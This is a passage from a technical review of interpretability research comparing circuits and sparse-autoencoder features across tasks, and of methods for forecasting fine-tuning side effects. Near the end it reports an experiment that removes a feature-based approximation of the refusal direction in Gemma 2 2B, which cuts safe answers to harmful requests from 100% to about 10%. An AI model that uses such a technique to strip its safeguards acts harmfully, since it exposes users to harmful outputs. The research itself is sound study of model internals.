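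### Redirecting the inhibition heads

The inhibition heads were the main difference between the two circuits, yet they were active on coloured objects too. They attended to all the listed colours, including the correct one, so their signal didn't help the model choose between them. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. If the mover heads respond to inhibition the same way on both tasks, this should make them attend less to those colours.

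Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. The mover heads provide better evidence, because the researchers did not alter them directly. These heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, their attention to the right colour rose slightly, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore seems to work in the same way on both tasks.

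The overlap shrank in larger models. Five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also in the top ten for coloured objects in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on coloured objects, and a fifth acted as a negative mover head. The model seems to have several heads for each job, so the number of shared top heads can fall to zero even when the model does the two tasks in a similar way.

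### Formal and functional language tasks

Some neuroscientists believe the human brain handles language in a network separate from the regions that handle reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar division in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented noun, concern the form of language. Their five functional tasks, which require the model to do something with language, include IOI, coloured objects, naming capitals, and remembering which box holds which object.

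For each task, they ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest number of top edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured recovery by faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ is the score when only the circuit's edges keep their normal values, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score when every edge takes its value from the paired prompt.

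The median Jaccard index between two tasks' edges was 0.11. This overlap is low but well above chance, because the circuits contained about 0.7 to 3% of a model's edges on average, and two random sets of 3% of the edges would have an index of 0.015. Differences in circuit size also limit the index. A circuit with 0.71% of the edges, the average for subject-verb agreement, cannot have an index above 0.24 with one that has 3%, the average for coloured objects.

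Related tasks did overlap more. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an index of 0.43. IOI, coloured objects and the box task averaged 0.27, which supports Merullo and colleagues' pairing in newer models. The 0.27 average is much lower than 0.78, but it is based on edges, which tend to overlap less than heads.

Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit included every MLP block, and that nearly all the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another, at all depths of the model. They call this the "MLP backbone". Excluding it cut each circuit to half its size or less, but reduced the median overlap index only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are hard to reconcile if only edges found in every circuit were excluded, because two circuits with half their edges in common would have an overlap index of at least 0.33. The exclusion may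 also have removed other edges attached to the MLP blocks, so it is unclear how much of the original overlap came from the backbone.

A second test measured function. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and calculated its faithfulness there.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
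| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlap counts in the first column show little sign of a division between formal and functional tasks, but the faithfulness scores in the second show a clearer one. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks in one cluster. A faithfulness of 0.11 is still poor, so the circuits are far from interchangeable.

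### Ablating another task's circuit

Two tasks can share components without sharing a method if every circuit contains the same MLP blocks. Li and Subramani make this objection to earlier work on circuit reuse, including Merullo and colleagues' paper. Li and Subramani's ablation test distinguishes components that two tasks share for a common reason from components that every task needs.

The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. In the main results, each prompt's circuit is its top 10% of units, and the consensus rule described earlier keeps the units that appear in the circuits of at least half of a task's prompts.

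Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task A loses when the researchers ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

the loss from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the other five. If ablating addition's circuit costs addition 90 points and the other circuits cost it 60 on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap near zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more to it than another task's circuit does.

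Li and Subramani scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient that treats attention weights and some other quantities as constants. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points and the median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, which measures how consistently the model uses the same units.

| Units | Scoring | Share of a prompt's circuit | Gap, zero-ablation | Gap, mean-ablation |
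|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task. Neurons are much more specific, but few of them recur. Both kinds of ablation give the same pattern, so it does not depend on the arbitrary choice of zero as the "off" value.

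The number of MLP blocks in the circuits explains the 0.7-point gap. At the main setting, the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the other five circuits include roughly 16 to 21 each. Ablating any of these circuits therefore switches off more than half of the MLP blocks, which would probably ruin performance on most tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and those for IOI and the logic task are identical, so ablating either one must have the same effect. Random control sets help little because they must exclude the task's own components, which leaves too few MLP blocks to make a set of the same composition.

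The result therefore shows only that these lists are too coarse to isolate a task, and some heads or MLP blocks may still be specific to one. With RelP, which selects fewer MLP blocks in the Gemma models, the gap was 13 to 14 points in those two models and about zero in the other three.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components that both tasks use and those exclusive to one task, counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so addition seems to have its own machinery at the component level. The researchers found no similar evidence for the other five tasks, where ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

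The 17 components that all six EAP-IG circuits share in Llama 3.2 3B are 14 MLP blocks, the attention sink described earlier and two other heads. One of these two heads directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in logic expressions and 47% to the names in IOI. The other attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Both appear to find the important tokens in many kinds of prompt, which is real shared work but little help in judging how related any two of the tasks are.

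### What the neuron results leave out

The large gap for neurons needs some qualification because the neuron circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55 to 72% of the model's accuracy on the colour questions and both sets of science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed an average of 26 to 31% on these tasks and addition. The gap is strong evidence of specificity for the harder science questions, since the other circuits have on average about 15 times as many neurons as theirs. But for the colour questions, some of the extra damage may come from ablating more neurons, since their own circuit is more than five times as large as the average of the others.

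The consensus rule is also a problem because it excludes about 96% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt from a task's neuron circuit (the median share kept is 3.9%). The overlap between two tasks is therefore measured only on the neurons that recur across each task's prompts. A near-zero overlap gives little information about the neurons that vary from prompt to prompt, some of which may serve both tasks on particular inputs.

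A circuit made of the components that recur across prompts can omit much of what the model uses to do the task. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, where the model still got every answer right after they ablated the 256 features in the IOI circuit. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. An overlap score for two such circuits could therefore mostly measure how similar their templates are.

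SAE features did not otherwise change the overall result. In Gemma 2 2B, the average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the 2,242 in neuron circuits. They were also somewhat more consistent, covering 17.3% of a prompt's circuit compared with 9.4% for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition.

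Changing the scoring method altered the list of heads and MLP blocks in a circuit more than changing the task did, which is worrying for anyone comparing circuits between tasks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. This is partly because EAP-IG puts more of the same MLP blocks in every circuit, which raises the overlap between tasks. For neurons, the two methods agreed even less on the same task, at 0.16, but the lists for two different tasks overlapped less than that in most cases. Overlap between neuron lists thus seems to reflect the task more than overlap between lists of heads and blocks does, although both depend heavily on the scoring method.

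### Several circuits for one task

Disagreement between methods could mean that one of them is wrong, or that the model has several sets of connections that can do the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They mainly searched for "sheaves", circuits that can do a task when every other edge contributes zero.

Their method learns which edges to keep by gradient descent, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training loss rewards correct answers and a small number of edges. It also penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. After finding one sheaf, Chen and colleagues repeat the search with an extra penalty for reusing that sheaf's edges.

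On IOI, this produced two sheaves that both chose the right name 100% of the time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. They shared 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, which cover grammar and the documentation of Python functions, pairs of working sheaves had indices of 5.1 to 11.0%. The overlap in nodes (heads and MLP blocks) was substantially higher. The sheaves therefore differ more in the connections between nodes than in which nodes they include.

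Overlap was low even without the penalty. In 20 such runs on IOI, which differed only in their random starting points and sampling, 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in any sheaf appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so there seems to be a small recurring core.

Starting from those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. With all three excluded, the search found no good sheaf for IOI as a whole, but it did find good ones after the researchers split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names.

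The sheaves are less conclusive about how the intact model works. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives are active in normal operation, not merely backups. But removing the first sheaf cut accuracy to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though it left 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges in place. If the second sheaf normally did the task independently, the model should still have done reasonably well. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or other parts of the model interfere with the second sheaf once the first is gone. A circuit's ability to do a task alone is therefore weak evidence that the intact model uses it that way.

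Circuits also disagree less when they must preserve more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a different method, Edge Pruning, from several random starting points. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the lowest Jaccard index between two runs was 0.064. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, it was 0.34. Circuits that give the same answer may otherwise behave differently, and a stricter requirement rules some of them out.

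### A counting argument for alternative circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ edges out of $E$. Now divide the possible outputs into small cells of width $\delta$. If no edge changes any score by more than $B$, the number of cells is at most

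$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of scores recorded for each. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and produce nearly the same outputs. With enough circuits per cell, two of them must also have few edges in common.

The argument is valid under its assumptions, but it applies to few cases. For this proof, the paper counts one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives $E = 156$ in GPT-2 small. There are fewer than $2^{156}$ ways to choose a circuit of a given size, and $K$ is at least $2^D$. The condition can therefore hold only if $D$ is below 156, which limits the dataset to fewer than 156 prompts even with one score per prompt. The proof also assumes that the matching circuits reproduce the full model's answers, but two circuits could agree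 with each other and both differ from the full model. The sheaves that Chen and colleagues found are better evidence that alternative circuits exist than the theorem is.

### What overlap means without a unique circuit

If a task has several working circuits, its overlap score with another task could be high or low depending on which circuits a researcher compares. The score is more meaningful when compared with the overlap between repeated searches on the same task. In the stricter Edge Pruning experiment, two runs on IOI could have an index as low as 0.34. Suppose the same method gave 0.30 for IOI and coloured objects. That would look like weak overlap against a maximum of 1, but it is close to the lowest agreement between IOI runs, so the two tasks might use almost the same machinery.

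Lists based on attribution scores avoid part of the problem because they estimate each unit's effect in the intact model, so they do not depend on which self-sufficient circuit a search happens to find. They are also more relevant to fine-tuning, where the gradient depends on everything active in the intact model. But attribution lists are also unstable. Chen and colleagues found that changing only the names in IOI prompts changed the edges that attribution patching selected. Repeating the scoring on different examples of one task would show how much of the difference between two tasks is this kind of noise.

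Low overlap also does not prove that two tasks are independent, because a task can have more than one circuit. The circuits found for two tasks may be mostly separate even though the intact model uses edges from both for each task. Fine-tuning on the first task could then change parts of the model that the second task uses but that are missing from the circuit found for it.

### Shared machinery and task-specific sharing

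Li and Subramani suggest that training may lead a model to develop general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, that support many behaviours and could help it handle new tasks. Mover heads fit this description well. Merullo and colleagues found some of them in the circuits for IOI, coloured objects and capitals, tasks that otherwise have little in common. On this view, heavy overlap between unrelated tasks is a fact about the model worth studying rather than a failure of circuit discovery.

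The reply seems right, but it does not make overlap a good measure of relatedness, because components that every task uses raise the score of every pair. Such components may still matter for side effects. If fine-tuning damaged an MLP block that all six tasks need, all six could get worse. Overlap from that block would correctly indicate some risk to each task, but not which task was most at risk.

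The baseline suggested earlier, unrelated tasks in the same format, can also separate the two kinds of sharing. For IOI and coloured objects, control tasks could present similar lists of names and objects but ask for something other than copying one of them. The researcher would then count the units that IOI and coloured objects share but the control tasks don't use. Li and Subramani's data allow a rough version of this correction. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for the harder science questions has 55 heads and MLP blocks, and it shares about 32 of them on average with another task's circuit, for a Jaccard index of about 0.39. Removing the 17 components that all six tasks share lowers the index to about 0.23. Some of the remaining overlap is probably still general machinery, because a component used by five of the six tasks stays in the count.

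An ablation would then test whether the remaining shared units do task-specific work. Let $S$ be the units that tasks A and B share but the control tasks do not use. The relevant quantity is

$$\frac{\Delta_A^S + \Delta_B^S}{2} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{control}}^S,$$

the average accuracy lost on the two tasks minus the average lost on the controls. If $S$ is general machinery that slipped through the first filter, both terms will be large and the difference small. If $S$ does work specific to A and B, the difference will be large. Ablating random sets with the same number of each kind of unit would show how much damage to expect from the loss of capacity alone.

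Han and colleagues came close to this design for neurons when they compared ablation damage within and across domains. But they ablated all of a task's top neurons together, including those the second task did not use, so their results cannot isolate the contribution of the shared neurons.

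## Forecasts of fine-tuning from sparse-autoencoder features

Comparing tasks by their SAE features should avoid the false overlap that polysemantic neurons create between unrelated tasks. Researchers can also look up what the shared features respond to, which makes a surprising overlap easier to check.

The effects of fine-tuning seem more concentrated when measured in SAE features than in raw activations. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used an SAE with 28,672 features to compare the model before and after training. Only 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. The change was spread more evenly across the raw dimensions of the residual stream, which makes its location harder to predict.

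These advantages depend on how well the SAE's dictionary, its list of features, matches what the model uses. In Li and Subramani's ablation tests, features were no more task-specific than neurons. Dictionaries also have several known defects that can change the count of shared features.

### How splitting a feature changes the count

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that track the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". A coarser dictionary might have one feature for both. This is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it much of a problem for interpreting a model, but it can badly distort an overlap score.

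Two invented tasks both ask for the first letter of a word, one using place names such as "London" and the other using common nouns such as "lemon". In this example, each task's set contains only letter features.

| Dictionary | Features for place names | Features for common nouns | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per letter | 26 | the same 26 | 1 |
| Separate features for capitals and lowercase | 26 for capitals | 26 for lowercase | 0 |

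The language model is the same in both rows, and the two dictionaries give identical reconstructions if both halves of each split feature keep the original's direction. Training the model on place names could still affect how it handles common nouns, through how later layers use that direction, even though the second dictionary shows no overlap between the two.

The two halves can count as the same feature by one measure and as different features by another. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions and by their co-activation, which is the average product of their activations divided by the root mean square of each. Co-activation is 1 if the features always fire in proportion. They prove that the two measures can disagree completely. In the example, the capital and lowercase features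 have a cosine of 1 but a co-activation of 0, because they never fire on the same token. Merging all features that point in nearly the same direction would restore the full overlap. But real split features may point in somewhat different directions, and then the result depends on how similar the directions must be for features to be merged.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of splitting them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a small dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes, and a larger one with a single feature for "blue square". A task about blue squares and a task about blue circles would share one of three features ("blue") in the small dictionary, a Jaccard index of 0.33, and no features in the larger one.

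Leask and colleagues also moved features between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 small. Some features from a larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstructions, which shows that the smaller one was incomplete. Others mostly duplicated what it already had. Large dictionaries also contain features that break down further. One for Einstein decomposed into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the purpose. It would be safer to report overlap scores at several dictionary sizes, for the same reason that it's safer to report them at several thresholds.

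### Features that go silent

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

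The penalty that keeps SAE features sparse can stop a general feature from firing when a more specific one does. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have unit-length directions at right angles, and the model's activation on the word "short" is their sum. Two separate features would each fire at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single unit-length feature pointing along the sum would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the general "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short".

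Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Two tasks that both rely on first letters could therefore share fewer features than expected just because one uses many words with absorbing features. *C2R* (2026) proposes a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption.

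### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder weights. Only 42% of features were shared for a layer of Pythia 160M and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, and the shared percentage fell as dictionary size increased.

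Comparing two tasks within one dictionary requires no matching of features between runs, but retraining the SAE could still change the score, by an amount that depends partly on which features differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell to about 8% after 10 billion tokens and then levelled off. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so they may not matter much for many purposes.

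Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In the models most affected, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more reproducible, which fits with Gerasimov and colleagues' result. The result for the top features is more worrying because an overlap score usually starts from the top of a ranking.

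The cause is a single direction that accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, mostly at a few token positions. Many different sets of features can add up to this direction, and each run produces a different one. Ablating one feature in a set upsets the balance among the rest, so that feature looks very important.

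Whether the same features recur across runs depends heavily on the type of SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 6% of the top 50 features recurred in another run with a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active, compared with 97% for an SAE using ReLU and an L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues also found the ReLU type much more stable, though its reconstructions were worse at a similar level of sparsity. Zhang and colleagues used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so their forecasts are probably less affected by this instability than most.

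Gerasimov and colleagues found that even unstable features lie in much the same subspace from run to run, but that each SAE divides this subspace differently. Comparing the subspaces that two tasks use might therefore give steadier results than counting individual features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An overlap score based on features can't include anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Published SAEs often seem to leave out very little, but Delisle and Tan show why this can mislead. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

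$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, this ratio is about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, and that variance should contain most of the information about a particular text.

A general-purpose dictionary may also miss more features in a specialised domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on one domain with the general Gemma Scope SAEs for the same two models. The specialised SAEs consistently explained about 15 to 20% more variance. If a general dictionary lacks the features that two medical tasks share, their overlap will look lower than it is.

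An SAE can do well on other standard tests, such as classifying inputs, without having found the features that the model computes with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes SAEs whose encoders kept random weights. One of them explained only 42% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained SAE, but classifiers that used its single best feature were right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the fully trained one.

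### Predicting which features will shift

Zhang and colleagues compute their SAE-based transferability score (STS) by predicting which features fine-tuning will change, then measuring how strongly a second domain engages them, rather than by counting the features that two tasks share.

For the prediction, they use in-context learning, which means putting worked examples in the prompt so that the model imitates them without any training. Earlier studies had found that this can affect a model's behaviour much as fine-tuning does. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on a training question $x$, and $h_j(c, x)$ its activation when worked examples $c$ from the training data come before the question. The predicted set is the $N$ features with the largest average squared change:

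$$D_N = \underset{j}{\mathrm{TopN}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,(h_j(c, x) - h_j(x))^2\,\big].$$

They use two worked examples and $N = 100$. The second step has two versions. The simpler one adds up the activations of the predicted features on questions $\tilde x$ from the second domain:

$$\mathrm{STS}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x} \sum_{j \in D_N} h_j(\tilde x).$$

The other measures how much those features change when worked examples $\tilde c$ from the second domain come before its questions:

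$$\mathrm{STS}_{\text{ICL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x} \sum_{j \in D_N} \big(h_j(\tilde c, \tilde x) - h_j(\tilde x)\big)^2.$$

Both versions differ from a plain count in which features they include and how they weight them. Suppose law and engineering questions each activate 40 of the 100 predicted features, but at an average of 0.1 for law and 2 for engineering. A count gives 40 for both, while $\mathrm{STS}_{\text{act}}$ gives 4 for law and 80 for engineering. Features that mathematics and engineering both use don't affect the score if training is not expected to change them. Unlike a Jaccard index, the score also depends on which subject is used for training and which for testing, because training on mathematics is predicted to change a different set of features from training on law.

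In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were among the 100 predicted. Two random lists of 100 from 28,672 features would share 0.35 features on average. The same method matched far fewer of the raw dimensions. Its feature predictions were about as accurate for other training data: the method correctly predicted 62 of 100 features for programming and 57 for conversations about health.

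Beating chance is only weak evidence here, because squared changes give more weight to features with large activations, and some of those might change a lot after any kind of training. One test would be to use programming examples to predict the effect of mathematics training. If the prediction is specific to the training data, the match should be much worse. Some indirect evidence suggests that it is specific. When a language model labelled features as mathematics, code or dialogue, the 500 features with the largest predicted shifts included 63 of 100 mathematics features but only 7 of 100 code features. However, the prompts were mathematics problems, which would activate mathematics features in any case.

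The features that changed seem to matter for mathematics. Setting the most-changed ones to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, while zeroing random features did not. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the model and trained only small added layers that read 3,000 predicted features at each of five layers. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, whereas the same method with random features reached 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%, so training on the predicted features can produce only part of the improvement, at least with this method.

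### How well the score predicts changes in performance

To test the full score, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on LIMO and measured their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 domains. They correlated the score with the absolute change in accuracy in each domain, using only the domains with the largest and smallest changes (apparently four of each, judging by the paper's wording).

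The last column of the table is a check calculated from the published changes in accuracy. It gives the correlation for a crude score that is 1 for engineering and 0 for the other seven domains.

| Model | $\mathrm{STS}_{\text{act}}$ | $\mathrm{STS}_{\text{ICL}}$ | Engineering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

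All but one of the published correlations are above 0.7, but the crude score does better than both versions of STS in two of the three models. Accuracy changed far more in engineering than in any other domain. In Gemma it fell by 9.3 points, and the next largest change was 3.7 points. A score can therefore get a high correlation by ranking engineering first, even if it distinguishes poorly among the other domains. The crude score relies on hindsight, while Zhang and colleagues' method had to identify engineering without it. But someone with no access to the model might also have guessed that mathematics training would affect engineering more than history. Rank correlations over all 14 domains would be more informative.

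Leaving out the middle domains probably matters less. In Llama, the changes are about 24% more spread out across the eight selected domains than across all 14. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, this wider spread would raise a correlation from about 0.75 to 0.81.

The score predicts how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall. Accuracy fell in nearly every domain in these experiments, so a large change was almost always a drop. If training helped some domains and harmed others, the score would not show which were which. The gradient formula had the same limitation for neurons.

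The comparisons with other methods are more encouraging. All of these correlations are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on LIMO:

| Measure | Correlation with size of change |
|---|---|
| Raw activations in the second domain | 0.03 |
| SAE activations in the second domain | 0.08 |
| Similarity of activations in the two domains | 0.11 |
| Similarity of activations before and after training | 0.61 |
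| STS | 0.79 |

The third row comes closest to an ordinary measure of relatedness, and it predicted almost nothing. The forecast's success seems to depend on knowing which features will shift. However, the baselines don't include a Jaccard index of the two domains' features, so it is unclear from the results how much better STS is than a plain count.

STS also did best with sparse, wide dictionaries. For Gemma, its correlation was 0.78 with about 13 active features per token and 0.65 with 109, though it didn't fall steadily in between. Absorption is also most common in sparse, wide dictionaries. It may harm STS less than a Jaccard index, because STS adds up activations over 100 features and doesn't require any particular feature to fire on both tasks.

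Zhang and colleagues then added 220 engineering and law examples to the LIMO training data in proportion to the two domains' scores, and the model's performance became more balanced between them. The model kept most of its improvement in mathematics, with 80.1% accuracy instead of 81.3%. But they had picked engineering and law because they already knew these had the largest and smallest drops. A practical test would choose the domains from the forecast alone.

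The forecast failed for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers instead of imitating given ones. The worked examples predicted far fewer of the features that shifted, and the score correlated only weakly with the changes in performance. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the features that had actually shifted, the correlation was strong again. The second step therefore still worked, but it needed information available only after training, so the score was no longer a forecast. It can still save the effort of testing the model in every domain.

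All three starting models were instruction-tuned, so they had been trained to follow worked examples and answer questions. In a model with only pretraining, in-context learning might predict less accurately what fine-tuning will change.

### Whether the old dictionary still fits

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested whether one dictionary can describe a model both before and after fine-tuning. They trained SAEs on the pretrained versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions, which had been fine-tuned much more extensively than Zhang and colleagues' models were on LIMO.

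The share of variance left unexplained by SAEs trained on the pretrained models rose by about 5% when the input changed from ordinary text to chat conversations, and by another 2 to 3% when the SAEs were applied to the chat model instead of the pretrained one. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text, not from fine-tuning. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The Qwen SAEs transferred with almost no loss, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations.

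Galichin and colleagues next looked at tokens for which the pretrained and chat models' activations differed substantially (cosine similarity below 0.9), which were about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, they found a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5 between the features active in the two models. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones.

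To check that the dictionary still described these tokens, they divided its squared error in reconstructing the chat model's activation by the squared distance between the two models' activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the pretrained model's activation is. This is a modest standard because the two models differ most on these tokens. Some of the low overlap may also come from weakly active features that moved in or out of the top 100, the number these TopK SAEs keep.

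Their study of refusal shows how drift could affect a forecast. In both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features that were most active on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model, and removed each approximation while the chat model answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% when they used the chat model's features, but only to about 70% when they used the pretrained model's.

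An overlap score based on the pretrained model's response to harmful requests would have missed most of the features that refusal later depended on, even though they were already in the dictionary. Formatting may explain part of the difference, because the pretrained model had no chat template and the researchers had to read its activations at a different kind of token. Still, the causal test supports the view that fine-tuning led the model to use other features.

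Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that even short fine-tuning can change SAE feature activations a lot. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model, and most of the training sets had 2,000 examples. After training on natural language inference, the average cosine similarity between the original and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960 for raw activations but only 0.557 for SAE features. The gap was much smaller at layer 7 (0.996 and 0.874).

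The raw cosine of 0.96 makes the change look smaller than it is, because it corresponds to adding a vector at right angles to the original and 29% as long. If a few large dimensions dominate the activations, as Delisle and Tan describe, the cosine can also stay high even when the other dimensions change a lot. But the SAE's features have thresholds, so a small change can switch one on or off. Neither number alone measures how much the model's computation changed, and a lower similarity between features doesn't mean that the old dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations badly.

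Chopra also looked for the features behind the change by finding the main directions in which training moved the activations, pushing the original activations along them, and recording which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features by topic. At layer 22, 25% of the listed features concerned code after training on school mathematics problems, and 40% did after training on natural language inference, although neither task involves programming.

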